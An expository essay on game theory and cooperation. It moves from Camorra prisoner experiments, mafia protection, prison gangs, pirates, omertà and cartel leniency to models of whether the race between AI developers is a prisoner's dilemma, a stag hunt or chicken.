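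Nese and colleagues think that cooperation among Camorra members fell in the second version because members reject rules imposed by outsiders. This explanation is doubtful, since cooperation fell even further among the students, and the person who could punish a Camorra member was another Camorra member. The punishments should have encouraged cooperation. After deducting the Camorra group's average penalties, a player with a cooperative partner got 21 tokens by cooperating and 11 by defecting, while a player whose partner defected lost 2 by cooperating and got 5 by defecting. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, in which cooperating was the better choice for anyone who thought their partner was at least 39% likely to cooperate. In fact, 65% of the Camorra members cooperated. For the students, the threshold was about 40%, but only 35% cooperated.

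The idea that Camorra members punish according to a code of honour only partly fits the results. Nearly all of them punished betrayal, but 46% also punished players who had cooperated with a cooperative partner, which no student did. Ordinary prisoners punished some cooperators too. Nese and colleagues call this opportunism, arguing that the victims were mostly people who had naively trusted a defector. But their statistical estimates indicate heavier punishment when both players had cooperated, so this part of the comparison is unreliable.

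### What prison volunteers can show

These experiments count against the idea that people who commit crimes can't cooperate with each other, but they are weaker evidence about how criminals behave outside prison. Some criminals get caught because they chose their partners badly or were betrayed by them, so prisoners may differ from criminals who stay free. The participants also volunteered, and some of those in Naples probably did so mainly to get out of their cells and avoid courses they disliked. The two Italian prison groups differed in their crimes as well as in Camorra membership. The Camorra group included men convicted of murder and drug dealing, while Nese and colleagues limited the ordinary group to property crimes.

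The stakes were small too. Players in the Italian experiment earned €12 to €15 on average, a little more than an inmate could spend in the prison canteen in a day. Someone who shares 30 tokens with a fellow prisoner might still cheat an accomplice out of the proceeds of a robbery.

Cooperation within a group is also weak evidence of how its members treat outsiders, and the Camorra prisoners played only with each other. Nese and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment with teenagers in Palermo. Those from a neighbourhood with a strong mafia presence were less trusting and less trustworthy than those from another part of the city, and favoured their own group more.

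The most serious difficulty is that the 87% who cooperated may have done so from fear of retaliation rather than loyalty. The researchers kept names secret and matched players at random, but they posted the final earnings in the prison recreation area. A Camorra prisoner who took 40 tokens from another member might have worried that someone would work out who he was. The authorities moved these inmates often, but they still lived among other Camorra members, and their families lived in a region where the clans were powerful.

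## Mafias and gangs as enforcers, and how the state breaks their silence

Two people who fear the same clan may keep an agreement even if they don't trust each other. Some criminal groups charge for enforcing such agreements. *The Sicilian Mafia* (Gambetta, 1993) describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Its customers include builders and landowners as well as smugglers.

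### Protection as a business

In 1863 a Neapolitan coachman complained that he had bought a horse that fell on slopes and was frightened by bells. He blamed this on the jailing of a Camorra member who used to supervise sales at the horse market and take a tip from both buyer and seller. Gambetta uses the story in his essay *Mafia* (2000) to explain why both paid. The buyer paid to avoid a bad horse, and the seller may have paid so that buyers would believe him, or so that the Camorra man would send customers to him rather than to his rivals.

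The price of such a guarantee depends on how much people distrust each other. Suppose a buyer gets 3 points for a sound horse, 0 for a bad one and 1 for not buying. With a guarantee, the buyer can count on 3 points. Without one, the buyer expects 3 points multiplied by the share of honest sellers, and won't buy if that is less than 1.

| Share of honest sellers | Most the buyer would pay for a guarantee |
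|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| One third or less | 2 |

A protector therefore earns most where cheating is common, and has a reason to keep it common. The coachman recalled that the same man had once helped him sell a blind horse as a sound one. The victim may have been a passing stranger whose business was worth little. But Gambetta suggests that an occasional fraud also advertises protection by showing what happens to people without it. He thinks mafiosi prefer to guarantee only some sellers for a similar reason. If a mafioso vouched for everyone, sellers could benefit without paying him, and buyers might start to attribute fair dealing to the sellers' own honesty.

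Mafiosi also settle disputes. Braccioli (2026), in *The Institutional Role of the Italian Mafia*, retells a case from Gambetta's book. A Palermo builder named Cassina won a contract to build river banks in Ribera, in another province, and his staff first contacted the local boss, Colletti. Cassina later said he had paid Colletti for solving problems with local people, and that Colletti had never intimidated him. During the work, some woodcutters who had agreed to take their pay in logs asked for cash instead. Colletti promised to deal with it, and the woodcutters got some money. A court might well have held them to the original agreement, but Cassina was paying for the dispute to end, whether or not the outcome was fair.

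One attraction of a mafioso is that he settles disputes quickly. In 2016 Italian courts took an average of 514 days to resolve a civil or commercial case at first instance, compared with 233 days across Europe. To find out whether slow courts help the mafia, Braccioli studied 140 court districts between 2014 and 2019. She focused on delays caused by judges' retirements and by the number of divorce and inheritance cases, which probably had little to do with organised crime. Each retirement left about 400 more cases pending, and 1,000 more pending cases increased the population living in mafia-controlled areas by 3.3%. This fits the idea that mafias compete with courts, but the evidence is indirect, because someone can live in a clan's territory without ever asking the clan to settle a dispute.

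### Doubts about the protection account

Buying protection can make sense for each customer and still leave them all worse off. Suppose two landowners each have crops worth 6 points, and thieves take half of each harvest. A mafioso charges each customer 2 points for guards, who can't stop the thieves but can drive them to an unguarded neighbour, who then loses everything. If both landowners hire guards, the thieves go back to taking half from each.

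| | Column hires no guards | Column hires guards |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hires no guards** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row hires guards** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the mafioso collects 4 points from two customers who would both be better off if neither had hired him.

Customers may not have much choice anyway. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who wrote a study of Sicily in 1876, thought it was often impossible to separate avoiding harm from gaining a benefit, because whatever bought off a gang's hostility could also bring its friendship. *Institutional Mistrust, Instrumental Trust, and the Privatization of Law* treats the mafia as a territorial ruler that imposes unwritten rules favouring its own members and backers, and can't create genuine trust. If so, Cassina's statement that he never felt intimidated proves little, since he had good reason not to risk refusing.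 Gambetta doesn't claim that the service is good for Sicily, and lists high murder rates, poor goods and the emigration of capable people among its results.

Peter Reuter raised a different objection, that many illegal markets seem to have no enforcer. He and Jonathan Rubinstein had studied bookmaking, loansharking and the numbers game (an illegal lottery) in New York in the mid-1970s. Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985) describes these markets as full of small, often short-lived businesses. In large parts of each market, newcomers could set up without facing threats. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it couldn't identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

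Reuter argues that illegality keeps businesses small. Without audited accounts they have trouble borrowing, and they can't advertise. Every employee might also inform on the others in return for a lighter sentence. If each has a 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 23% in a business with five employees and 64% in one with twenty. Violence doesn't easily create a monopoly either. A gang can threaten a competitor only if it can find him, and a fearsome reputation attracts the police as well as deterring rivals.

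Reuter accepts that New York may have been unusually hard to control, because it had five mafia families and several independent prosecutors. He also accepts that bookmaking in Miami was once centrally controlled, through corruption and a monopoly on the wire service that bookmakers relied on.

Gambetta's list of businesses that suit mafiosi includes land, water, auctions, ports and building, most of which can't move out of a mafia's reach. Dimico, Isopi and Olsson found in *Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* that the mafia's presence in Sicilian towns in the 1880s was strongly related to orange and lemon production. The owner of a lemon grove is much easier to find than a bookmaker with a telephone, so Reuter's findings limit Gambetta's account more than they contradict it.

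### Prison gangs and their members' debts

Prisoners can't move out of reach either, but a large prison is full of strangers. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek argues that this is why gangs came to govern California's prisons. Inmates used to rely on an unwritten convict code. They knew each other, and a man who informed on others or didn't pay his debts lost their respect and help. But between the late 1970s and 2006 the number of inmates rose from around 20,000 to more than 170,000, and they could no longer keep track of everyone's reputation.

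Gangs made the group's reputation matter instead. Suppose an inmate buys heroin on credit and doesn't pay. The seller complains to the leader of the debtor's gang, and the gang pays the debt, makes the debtor work it off, or beats him. In a prison with 4,000 inmates and eight gangs, the seller only needs to know which gangs honour their members' debts. Each gang can find out more about its own members than a seller could, and it checks whether newcomers have informed on anyone. Since the other members may have to pay or fight over a man's debts, they also have a reason to stop him from borrowing too much.

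California's women's prisons held far fewer people and didn't develop such gangs. Inmates there kept judging each other individually. Skarbek found a similar pattern in England, where prisons are smaller and many inmates already know each other from outside. These comparisons support his argument about size, although men's and women's prisons also differ in other ways, including how violent they are.

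Gang rule involves little consent. A man entering a Californian prison can hardly refuse to join the group that matches his race or home region, and one who leaves it may need protective housing. Group responsibility also means people suffer for debts they didn't incur, and a quarrel between two men can turn into a riot. Gang leaders try to prevent riots because a lockdown interrupts the drug trade. The threat of punishment in prison also affects people outside. The Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, taxes drug dealers on the streets of Southern California, who pay because they expect to be in jail sooner or later.

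### Pirates and their captains

Members of a pirate crew had more control over their leaders. They needed a captain whom everyone would obey in battle, but a man with that much power could also take their food and loot. In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson examined how Atlantic pirates of the early eighteenth century dealt with this problem. Before a voyage, the crew agreed on written rules called articles. They elected the captain and could remove him, and he had full command only while they were chasing or fighting another ship. A second elected officer, the quartermaster, handed out food, divided the loot and punished minor offences.

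The articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew gave the captain and the quartermaster two shares of the loot each and an ordinary sailor one. Anyone who cheated the company risked marooning. Written rules also made it easier for the crew to act together against a bad captain. If the captain took three shares, everyone could see that he had broken the articles and knew that the others saw it too. In 1718 Charles Vane's crew voted him out after he refused to attack a French warship.

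This arrangement suited a small group living in one place. The average crew had about 80 men, according to Leeson's figures, and they could not easily hide food or plunder from one another. They also held the ship in common, having stolen it, whereas a merchant captain answered to owners on shore and could mistreat his sailors without losing his job.

Most pirates seem to have joined willingly. Crews forced some captives to sign the articles, though men on trial for piracy had an obvious reason to claim they had been forced. Historians know the articles mainly from trial records and a 1724 book by an author who called himself Captain Charles Johnson, so the surviving examples may not be typical. The articles did nothing for the sailors whom pirates robbed and tortured. A mafia's customers are in some ways more like those sailors than like the crew. Cassina, for example, had no vote on who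 ran Ribera.

### Omertà as a change in payoffs

Criminal enforcers need people not to talk to the police. In *Omertà*, Schneider and Schneider translate the mafia's rule very roughly as a code of "silence before the law". They describe it as second nature to mafiosi in the Sicilian town where they did fieldwork in the 1960s.

Suppose the police arrest two mafiosi, who cooperate with each other by staying silent. In the usual payoff table, a man whose partner stays silent gets 3 if he also stays silent and 5 if he talks. He therefore does better to stay silent if the expected penalty for talking exceeds 2. If a prosecutor's offer raises the payoff for talking from 5 to 7, the penalty must exceed 4 to keep him silent.

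The expected penalty depends on the mafia's chances of finding the witness. If it would cost him 10 points and the mafia finds half of all witnesses, the expected penalty is 5, so he refuses even the better offer. If witness protection reduces the chance to 30%, the expected penalty falls to 3. The payoffs with the better offer are then:

| | Column stays silent | Column talks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
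| **Row talks** | 4, 0 | −2, −2 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each man wants to talk only if the other stays silent. A prosecutor who wants both to talk can ask for a harsher sentence for anyone convicted on a partner's evidence. If this lowers S from 0 to −3, talking becomes the dominant strategy. American plea bargaining often uses both methods at once, by threatening the defendant with a long sentence if he loses at trial and offering a much shorter one if he pleads guilty and testifies.

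*Omertà, vendetta y buen desempeño económico de las organizaciones criminales* (March Poquet, 2019) describes a contest in which the state and the criminal organisation take turns changing the prisoner's payoffs. The state offers him a shorter sentence, and the organisation makes silence more attractive by paying for his lawyer and supporting his family while he is in prison. If that support raises R from 3 to 4, a penalty above 3 for talking is enough to keep him quiet, even with the prosecutor's better offer. The state may then hide him, and the organisation may threaten to kill a relative or friend instead.

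People keep quiet out of conviction as well as fear. Gambetta points out that members who believe in omertà need fewer threats, and that silence makes violence safer for those who use it. Violence in turn gives people another reason to stay silent. Outsiders may have no way to tell which motive keeps a witness from talking.

### Buscetta and the Palermo maxi-trial

For a long time the Italian state had little success against this silence. A major trial of Sicilian mafiosi that opened in 1967 ended with every defendant acquitted. Another, with 114 defendants, produced ten convictions. In 1969 a third court acquitted all 64 men from Corleone who were tried over a mafia war that had killed more than fifty people. Witnesses faced intimidation, somebody tampered with the evidence, and no mafioso testified. When a mafioso named Leonardo Vitale did confess in 1973, the authorities treated him as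 mentally ill. Killers shot him in 1984, a few months after his release.

Tommaso Buscetta, whose relatives the mafia had been murdering, began to talk after his arrest in 1983. He told the judge Giovanni Falcone about the Commission, a group of leading mafiosi who settled disputes and took important decisions. Prosecutors could then argue that the leaders were responsible for crimes others had committed for the organisation. A 1982 law also helped by making mafia membership a crime in itself. The law defined a mafia partly by the silence its intimidation produces.

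Buscetta and a second witness, Salvatore Contorno, provided most of the crucial evidence at the Palermo maxi-trial. The trial had 474 defendants and ended in December 1987 with 360 convictions. The court gave 19 leading bosses and killers life sentences and imposed other prison terms totalling 2,665 years. Buscetta received a new identity in the United States, which had run a witness protection programme since the early 1970s. The US Marshals Service, which operates the programme, says that no witness who followed its rules has been killed.

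### The 1991 law on collaborators

Italy introduced its own programme in 1991. One decree offered protection to people whose evidence put them in danger. Another increased penalties for mafiosi but reduced them for those who helped prosecutors. Over the next two decades more than a thousand mafiosi did so.

Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues tried to estimate the law's effects in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (2013, revised 2014). Police recorded 719 mafia murders in 1991 and 119 in 2007. Murders in regions with little organised crime didn't rise and fall in the same way, while robberies of banks and post offices increased during the 1990s.

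They also calculated the ratio of prosecutions to crimes reported by the police. Prosecutors deal with collaborators directly, so new evidence from them should raise this ratio. It climbed to about 2 for mafia association but stayed around 1 for ordinary criminal association. In the four southern regions where mafias are strongest, the ratio for mafia cases rose by 0.116 a year between 1993 and 2005, four times as fast as for the other cases.

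Collaborators also came forward more often where courts convicted more defendants, presumably because a man who expects an acquittal gains little from an offer of a shorter sentence. Few mafiosi talked before they were under investigation.

The fall in murders is weaker evidence for the law than it looks. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that Italy may have changed other aspects of law enforcement at the same time, or passed the law just when many mafiosi were ready to defect. In 1992 mafia bombs killed Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino. The state then sent soldiers to Sicily, tightened prison conditions for mafiosi and arrested the leading boss, Totò Riina. March Poquet notes that Bernardo Provenzano, who later led the Sicilian mafia, imposed a policy of keeping out of sight. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the mafia avoiding attention rather than shrinking. The prosecution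 figures measure more directly what the law was meant to change, but local data begin only in 1993, so they can't show what was happening in each province before the law.

The law worked less well against the 'Ndrangheta, whose former members made up only 95 of the 833 collaborators in the programme at the end of 2008. Its clans recruit from families, so a member who testifies may have to accuse his own brothers. Acconcia and colleagues' model implies that prosecutors must offer more to members of such close-knit groups, perhaps money as well as a full amnesty. Some people won't accept any offer. Riina and Provenzano both died in custody without cooperating, despite several life sentences.

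Generous offers can also make it easier for bosses to recruit. Someone with a 30% chance of arrest and a ten-year sentence expects three years in prison. If talking would cut his sentence to two years, he would expect about seven months, and might join for less money. Fear of reprisals offsets some of this effect, but less as the state protects its witnesses better.

### What the state pays for testimony

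The mafia often took revenge on collaborators' families. In 1993 Santino Di Matteo began telling prosecutors about Falcone's murder, in which he had taken part. Mafiosi kidnapped his 12-year-old son, held him for more than two years and strangled him. Giovanni Brusca, who ordered the killing, had also set off the bomb that killed Falcone. After his own arrest in 1996, Brusca became a collaborator too. His release in 2021, after 25 years in prison, outraged many Italians. Falcone's sister Maria said that the news pained her, but that her brother had wanted the law on collaborators and people should respect it.

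Collaborators may also lie, since a false story can shorten their sentences as much as a true one if prosecutors believe it. In the 1990s Vincenzo Scarantino falsely confessed to a part in Borsellino's murder, and his evidence helped send several innocent men to prison for life. Another mafioso, Gaspare Spatuzza, contradicted his account in 2008, but the men stayed in prison until October 2011, when a court suspended their sentences. Italian law requires other evidence to support an accomplice's testimony, but the courts had accepted Scarantino's story anyway.

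In 2001 Italy tightened the rules for collaborators. They now have six months to disclose what they know, which makes it harder to invent stories later, and they must normally serve at least a quarter of their sentence before release. This reduces the injustice of letting murderers off lightly, but it also reduces T, so the mafia needs a smaller threat to keep people silent.

### The first cartel member to confess

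Governments use the same approach against companies that secretly agree to fix prices. In 1993 the United States began guaranteeing immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation, and to any of its executives who cooperated. The other members would get no such guarantee.

Suppose two firms each expect 3 more points of profit from their cartel. Conviction carries a fine of 10 points, and investigators have a 20% chance of proving the case without a confession. If both firms stay silent, each expects 3 − 2 = 1 point. A firm that confesses alone gets 0, and its partner loses 10. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 5.

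| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 1, 1 | −10, 0 |
| **Row confesses** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

This is a stag hunt, so the cartel can survive if its members trust each other. But Row does better by confessing if the chance that Column will confess is above one in six. If the remaining profit were below 2 points, confessing would be dominant and trust wouldn't help. Executives rarely have to worry that a former partner will kill their children, so an offer of leniency may be enough to make them confess, even without a protection programme.

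Nathan Miller tested the American policy in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using two decades of federal cases. Cartel discoveries rose soon after the policy changed and then fell below their earlier level. Miller interprets this to mean that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The later fall could also mean that cartels had become better at hiding, but that wouldn't explain the initial rise.

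Laboratory experiments let researchers observe cartels that nobody reports. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran an experiment in which players set prices and could form illegal cartels. When there were fines but no leniency, players formed fewer cartels, but those cartels charged higher prices. Players who reported a cartel were fined too, but some still reported to punish a partner who had undercut them, so the law gave cartels a way to discipline their members. Leniency deterred more cartels from forming, although the ones that still formed were more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level only when players could earn a reward for reporting.

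## Whether the race between AI developers is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who build AI want their companies to hold back together, which competition law tries to prevent. By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that pacing development was in everyone's interest.

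In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer's best move is to race whatever its rivals do. A developer that would slow down if its rivals did is in a stag hunt instead, and needs only to be confident enough that they will. A reader commenting on *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point* suggests that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may only mean that each developer's best move depends on what the others do.

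### What the players choose and what they get

Defecting here means racing, or developing AI as fast as possible. Cooperating can mean pacing, which holds development to a rate that safety work can match, or stopping altogether. The difference matters because a developer that paces still expects to have the technology eventually, whereas one that stops for good gives up its benefits.

The payoffs are also harder to estimate than prison terms or cartel profits. Nobody has yet won this race, lost it or caused the disaster that the petitioners fear, so each payoff is a judgement about how good winning would be, how bad losing would be and how likely a disaster is. Two people who agree about everything that has happened so far can still assign different payoffs, and so disagree about which game the developers are playing.

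### The crossover between two games

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong from August 2026, shows how the game depends on the chance of disaster. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. A side that builds it alone keeps control of it with probability 1 − q and gets W. With probability q it loses control, and both sides get D, a large negative number. A side whose rival wins and keeps control gets −W. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The payoffs are then:

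- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = qD, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − q)W + qD

P is above S whenever q is below 1, so each side does better to build if the other is building. If the other side is not building, the choice depends on whether T is above 0. It is 0 when (1 − q)W equals q|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss, and so when

q = W/(W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this value and a stag hunt above it. If W is 10 and D is −90, the value is 10%.

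| | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| T (building alone) | 5 | −10 |
| R (neither builds) | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (only the other side builds) | −14 | −26 |

With a 5% chance of disaster, each side gains 5 points by building while the other waits. With a 20% chance, a side loses 10 points by building alone, so neither would break a pause that it expected the other to keep. But if Column is building, Row expects −18 points if it also builds and −26 if it waits. Row can therefore have a reason to join a race that it expects to end badly for itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar result in a model of investment and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

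The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued earlier in 2026 that fear of disaster couldn't prevent a race unless the probability of disaster was "well north of 50%". In the post's model, the crossover is at 50% only if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

Even above the crossover, Row has reason to pause only if it believes that the probability of Column pausing is at least (1 − q)W/(q|D|). When W is 10 and D is −90, this threshold works out as follows.

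| Chance of disaster (q) | Confidence needed that the other side will pause |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | No amount is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar crossover in a different way. They assume that one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either speeds up by neglecting safety, both lose c. A cautious country still has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that speeds up.

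Speeding up against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 24 points. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. Once one country has sped up, both bear the cost c, so the other has no reason to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

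### Assumptions that change the game

The LessWrong model has two equally matched sides that choose once. It assumes that whoever finishes first settles the outcome, so a loser's AI can't cause a disaster later. It also assumes that if neither side builds, no third party does and nothing else happens. Several of these assumptions make a large difference.

Suppose Row is ahead and would win 80% of the time if both built. With a 5% chance of disaster, Row's payoff from a race rises from −4.5 to 1.2, while Column's falls to −10.2. Row would now rather race than have both sides pause, so for Row the game is deadlock, while Column is still in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to pause would have to offer Row something extra.

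The model also assumes that disaster is as likely with a lone builder as with two in a race, although a builder with no competitor can take more care. If the chance is 5% with a lone builder and 20% in a race, then T is 5, R is 0, P is −18 and S is −14, which makes the game chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If Row is certain that Column will build, Row does better to drop out, because a careful rival is less dangerous than a race.

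The most doubtful assumption is that both sides agree on q. If they disagree, the more optimistic side's estimate determines which game they play. Suppose Row puts the chance of disaster at 20% and Column puts it at 5%. Column will build regardless of what Row does. Row, knowing this, will build too, even though it estimates a payoff of −18 for both.

The post argues that the heads of the leading Western AI companies take disaster seriously enough for a pause to be possible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible", which could mean 1% or 30%. With W at 10 and D at −90, an executive who meant 1% would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

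### Cutting corners on safety

A developer usually decides how much safety work to do as it builds, rather than making a single choice about whether to build, and doing a little less may put it ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a race of this kind between any number of teams.

Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ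 is large, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

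s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter rivals and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5. Each then expects 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. This is much like a prisoner's dilemma, except that the players defect by degrees.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

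| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities, because they can tell when cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader cuts its precautions until the team behind would gain nothing by cutting further. The leader's safety level, s, is then its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams. A leader only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses s = 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster, while a leader a full point ahead could be completely safe.

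In this model, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are never more dangerous than teams that know only their own or teams that know everyone's. Knowing everyone's capability can be more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when skill counts for little and enmity is low.

Armstrong and colleagues recognise that secrecy can also keep the teams from trusting each other enough to reach an agreement. The effect of information may reverse when firms can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

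In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can refuse to build, and a bitter rival's success is at least as bad as disaster. If real teams think disaster would be many times worse than losing, we should expect them to take more care than the table suggests.

### The number of developers

The table shows a higher risk with five teams than with two. A team with only a one in five chance of winning gives up less by taking risks, because it would probably have lost anyway. But Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, since the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

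Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider how each firm divides its money and other resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. In their account, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

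In their model, firms also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit firms whether or not they had taken part: "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

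This could explain why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why some of them ask for regulation that would bind their own companies. It also means that limiting resources, such as computing power, can backfire. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms use some of the extra resources for safety.

More developers also make it harder to trust that everyone will pause. In the LessWrong model with a 20% chance of disaster, one of two developers should pause if the other is at least 44% likely to. If there are five developers, and everyone who builds has an equal chance of winning, the fifth should pause only if each of the other four, deciding independently, is at least about 80% likely to. At that threshold, there is only about a 42% chance that all four will pause.

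### A moratorium between states

Governments could impose a pause on all their developers at once, which would leave fewer players. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when two rival states would each find this worthwhile. In their model, a state that pauses moves more slowly than one that races, but it causes no disaster if it wins, while a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing one. Superintelligence still arrives if both states pause, so the pause is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban.

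A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − w, where w is the winner's advantage, and a disaster costs both states C. Another quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, the more capable state is almost sure to win, and a state that cuts corners gains a large advantage over one that doesn't. A state has no reason to break a mutual pause if

C ≥ (w/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

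where L is its chance of losing if both pause. A second formula gives the point at which it would pause even against a rival that races. For two equally capable states, the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage (w) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can hold if C is above | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

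Below the lower threshold the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt. Above the higher threshold, they don't need to trust each other, because each would pause whatever the other did. This is the case in the example with W = 10 and D = −90, where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. In this model, when σ is 0.1, a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. In the LessWrong model, a side that waits while its rival builds is sure to lose, so there is less hope of cooperation at the same 15% risk.

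When one state is ahead, the two may want different things. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both act alike, w is 1 and σ is 0.1. If a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does better to pause even though the laggard will race. The laggard joins the pause only if C is above 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. These show that concern has spread, but signing a declaration is much easier for a government than stopping its own developers. The researchers also chose the 15% figure themselves, basing it loosely on surveys of experts. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which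 campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

### The case for racing

All these models treat disaster as a serious possibility. Someone who thinks it very unlikely, and expects large benefits even for those who come second, is in a different game. Suppose q is 1% and a loser gets 5 points, because it can use the medicines and other inventions that the winner's AI produces. With W at 10 and D at −90, the payoffs are:

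| | Column waits | Column builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row waits** | 0, 0 | 4.1, 9 |
| **Row builds** | 9, 4.1 | 6.5, 6.5 |

This is deadlock, because a treaty that stopped both sides would leave each of them 6.5 points worse off. Even losing the race is better than having no race. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when q is between 7.7% and 10%. It is deadlock below that range and a stag hunt from 10% up.

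The benefits may also look larger to the people making the decision than to an outside observer. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that rapid progress could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives for a very long time. Investors also have a stake in speed. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

Neither the RAND model nor the moratorium model can represent this view. In both, someone still wins the prize if everyone slows down, and the delay doesn't reduce its value. A mutual slowdown is therefore better than a race in these models, which the optimists dispute. Surveys don't resolve the disagreement. Roussel and colleagues cite one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so about half or more put the chance lower.

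Other people accept that the danger is real but think a rival's victory would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind on AGI could fall behind permanently. He expected any treaty to be unstable, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. Ash's version of the argument is that a country can own a nuclear weapon without using it and can retaliate after an attack, but a country that agrees not to build superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

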